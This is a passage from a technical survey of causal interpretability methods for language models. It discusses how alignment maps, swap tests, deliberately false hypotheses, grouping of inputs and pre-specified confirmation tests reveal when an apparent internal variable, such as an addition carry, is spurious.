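A third task used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and a false rule that entertainment is positive and food is negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps between food and entertainment multiplied the probability of the label the rule predicts, relative to the other label, by about 37, even on nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data. Testing on new words therefore didn't expose the false rule. Swaps within a category did reveal a fault, because they changed the ratio about fourfold on average when they should have had no effect.

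### A carry in two-digit addition

It is much more plausible that a network uses a carry to add than that it uses gender to determine the number of a verb. In 27 + 64, the final digits add to 11, so a person writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens, which gives 91. In 18 + 11, there is no carry. If a network represents the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value in the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

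Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier work using rotations had not found the carry. Sutter and colleagues used a rotation plus a linear map and changed the answers as predicted with high accuracy on 1,000 held-out items. A researcher might reasonably conclude that the network represents the carry and that rotations are too restrictive to find it.

Several further results count against this conclusion. In the most effective layer, the plane had the same layout as in the gender task. Ordinary prompts lay in the middle, the carry separated them along one diagonal, and moving them along the other diagonal added or subtracted 10.

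The researchers also removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The network therefore hardly needs this plane for addition, although 98.8% is somewhat below the range for random planes. The ablation also has the weakness Jiang identified, since removing two dimensions may leave the carry readable from others. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss.

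The most convincing evidence comes from deliberately false versions of the hypothesis. The researchers trained maps so that the same swap would add or subtract n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. With n = 3, the swap above should change 91 to 88. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, although no correct method of addition has a carry worth 3. A high score for 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the network represents a carry.

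This comparison measures how well a causal test can do when the hypothesis is known to be wrong, as Jin and Rinard did for probes by altering the meanings of commands. Synthetic data make such comparisons easy, because researchers can change one rule and calculate the answer that every swap should produce.

Llama might still encode a carry variable nonlinearly, in a way that neither kind of map can find.

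### What an unrestricted map can do

Causal tests can use nonlinear alignment maps to account for possible nonlinear encodings. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, proves that under certain assumptions, arbitrary invertible maps can match any network to any algorithm.

Suppose the map turns the activation for each input x into a pair, (V(x), name of x), where V is the proposed variable. Swapping V from source s to base b gives (V(s), name of b). If no real input has this pair, the inverse map can send it to any activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network doesn't need to represent V, because the map itself calculates V and stores the result of every swap.

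This construction depends on three assumptions:

- Different inputs must produce different activations, or the map couldn't identify them. Sutter and colleagues treat this as an established property of transformers.
- The network's ordinary answers must agree with the algorithm, because swapping in the same value of V changes nothing.
- For every answer the algorithm might require, some activation at the chosen layer must make the network produce it.

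A network that has learned its task can easily meet these requirements. The construction also needs to cover only swaps between real inputs, which are the swaps that interchange intervention accuracy measures.

Even a simple nonlinear map can make it unclear what a system computes. In a 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that receives two pairs of bits. It first computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then outputs Y, which is 1 if L and R are equal and 0 otherwise. A second circuit also computes L, but it calculates Y directly from all four bits, without computing R separately.

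A causal test can still find R in the second circuit after a change of coordinates. Suppose the change replaces Y with a variable that is 1 when L and Y are equal and 0 otherwise. This variable always equals R. For example, if L = 1 and Y = 0, the new variable is 0, and R must also be 0. Changing the new variable in these coordinates changes the circuit's answer as changing R would. Whether the second circuit "has" R therefore depends on whether such a change of coordinates is acceptable.

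### Generalisation and prediction

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states counts, too many systems seem to carry out too many computations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the question of which mappings to accept is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

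One way to test an alignment map is to fit it on some inputs, freeze it, and use it to predict the effects of edits on other inputs. A map that only stores the result of every swap fails this test because it has no results for new inputs. But the false rules about gender, sentiment and carrying all worked on held-out data. New examples of the same kind won't reveal that a rule is false if the discriminative direction still separates them and the steering direction still has the same effect.

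A better test uses a variable whose effect depends on the rest of the input, such as the colour of a disc in Othello. If editing a direction has the right effect on many different boards, that direction must have a specific role in the network's computation, although the edit alone doesn't show whether real inputs set the direction according to the disc's colour. Synthetic data help with this test because researchers can generate many contexts and calculate the correct effect in each.

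Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out another limit of interchange intervention accuracy, which is that it compares the network's answer with the algorithm's regardless of how the algorithm reached it. Their method therefore doesn't need an algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four possible labels and specifies that the base should take on the position chosen in the source. On a standard benchmark, their method did about as well as supervised alignment search with the same amount of data and training.

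If a method can achieve such scores without an algorithm, the scores alone can't support one algorithm over another that predicts the same answers after every swap. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because success with a nonlinear map is weaker evidence.

### Finding where a hypothesis holds

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which inputs fail. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

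They first tried this on a 12-layer transformer that they had fine-tuned on a synthetic logic task. The correct answer was

(A and B) or C

where A, B and C each depend on whether two tokens in the input match, and each is true half the time. The researchers deliberately started with a crude hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Alignment search found a location that seemed to carry the answer, with an accuracy of about 78%.

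The swap results divided the inputs into two groups, with "A and B" always false in one and always true in the other. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between them. This would be expected if the location carried only C, because the edited network would then combine the source's C with the base's "A and B". Its answer would differ from the source's only if C was false in the source and "A and B" had different values in the two inputs. That happens in 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, of pairs, so accuracy would be 81%, close to the observed figure.

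The researchers repeated the procedure for "A and B" and split that expression into its two parts. They conclude that the network computes the formula as written rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". The groups were easy to interpret because the true values of A, B and C were available for every input, as in any synthetic dataset.

The method was used to test whether Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model, answers a question about a statement by using the statement's position in a list. The model read ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. Swaps supported the hypothesis mainly for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between.

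However, high accuracy within a group is not always evidence for the variable. Li and colleagues also searched the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing English with English should change nothing, so success within these groups doesn't show that the edited part of the activations carries language. They conclude that this part separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

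The method is more useful for explaining a middling score than for checking whether a high one is misleading, because a parasite feature that worked on nearly every pair would produce one large group, with no sign of a problem.

### New formats and pre-specified tests

Another check is whether an edit still works when the same task appears in a different format. *Causality Is Not Invariance* found that function vectors, which resemble task vectors, can change a model's behaviour without being invariant to the input format (cited in Shan, 2026, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*). Synthetic data make this check easy too, since a program can give every symbol a new token. But failure in a new format doesn't rule out a variable that the network encodes separately for each format, as the Classic–Iago model did with its boards.

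Researchers can also get false positives by trying many variables, layers and maps and reporting the combination that works. Shan tried to prevent this by fixing 36 candidate tests and the success criteria before examining the confirmation data. The tests checked whether, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an operation learned from one set of symbols could be transferred to another. The sets were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings.

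For example, the model might have to give the next or previous item in a list. Shan recorded activations for "the one before 3" and "the one after 3", and subtracted the second from the first. Adding this difference to the activation for "the one after i" should move the model's answer from j towards h. The recorded activations couldn't simply contain the right answer, because i corresponds to 8, not 3.

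Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on the confirmation data, but only one, the example above, passed on both. Of the four that passed only on the first set, two failed the statistical test on the confirmation data, and two no longer qualified because the model wasn't accurate enough on the task. Without the confirmation stage, a researcher might have reported all five.

For the successful candidate, the edit moved the answer 55% of the way from "next" to "previous". Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3%, but the vector for a wrong operation moved it about 29%. The wrong-operation vector was the more informative control because its result suggests that about half the effect was not specific to the operation.

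A single independent researcher ran this study on one model and recorded the plan in a private log, not a public registry. A second software package produced the same numbers for the successful candidate, which makes a programming error less likely but isn't a replication on new data. With a small network trained on synthetic sequences, a researcher could generate new data and retrain it from several random seeds.

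Specifying the plan in advance doesn't protect against parasite features, because a map that exploits the geometry of a network's activations can work just as well on confirmation data. To detect them, the plan would have to include hypotheses the researchers know are false, such as a carry worth 3, and require the real hypothesis to do clearly better.
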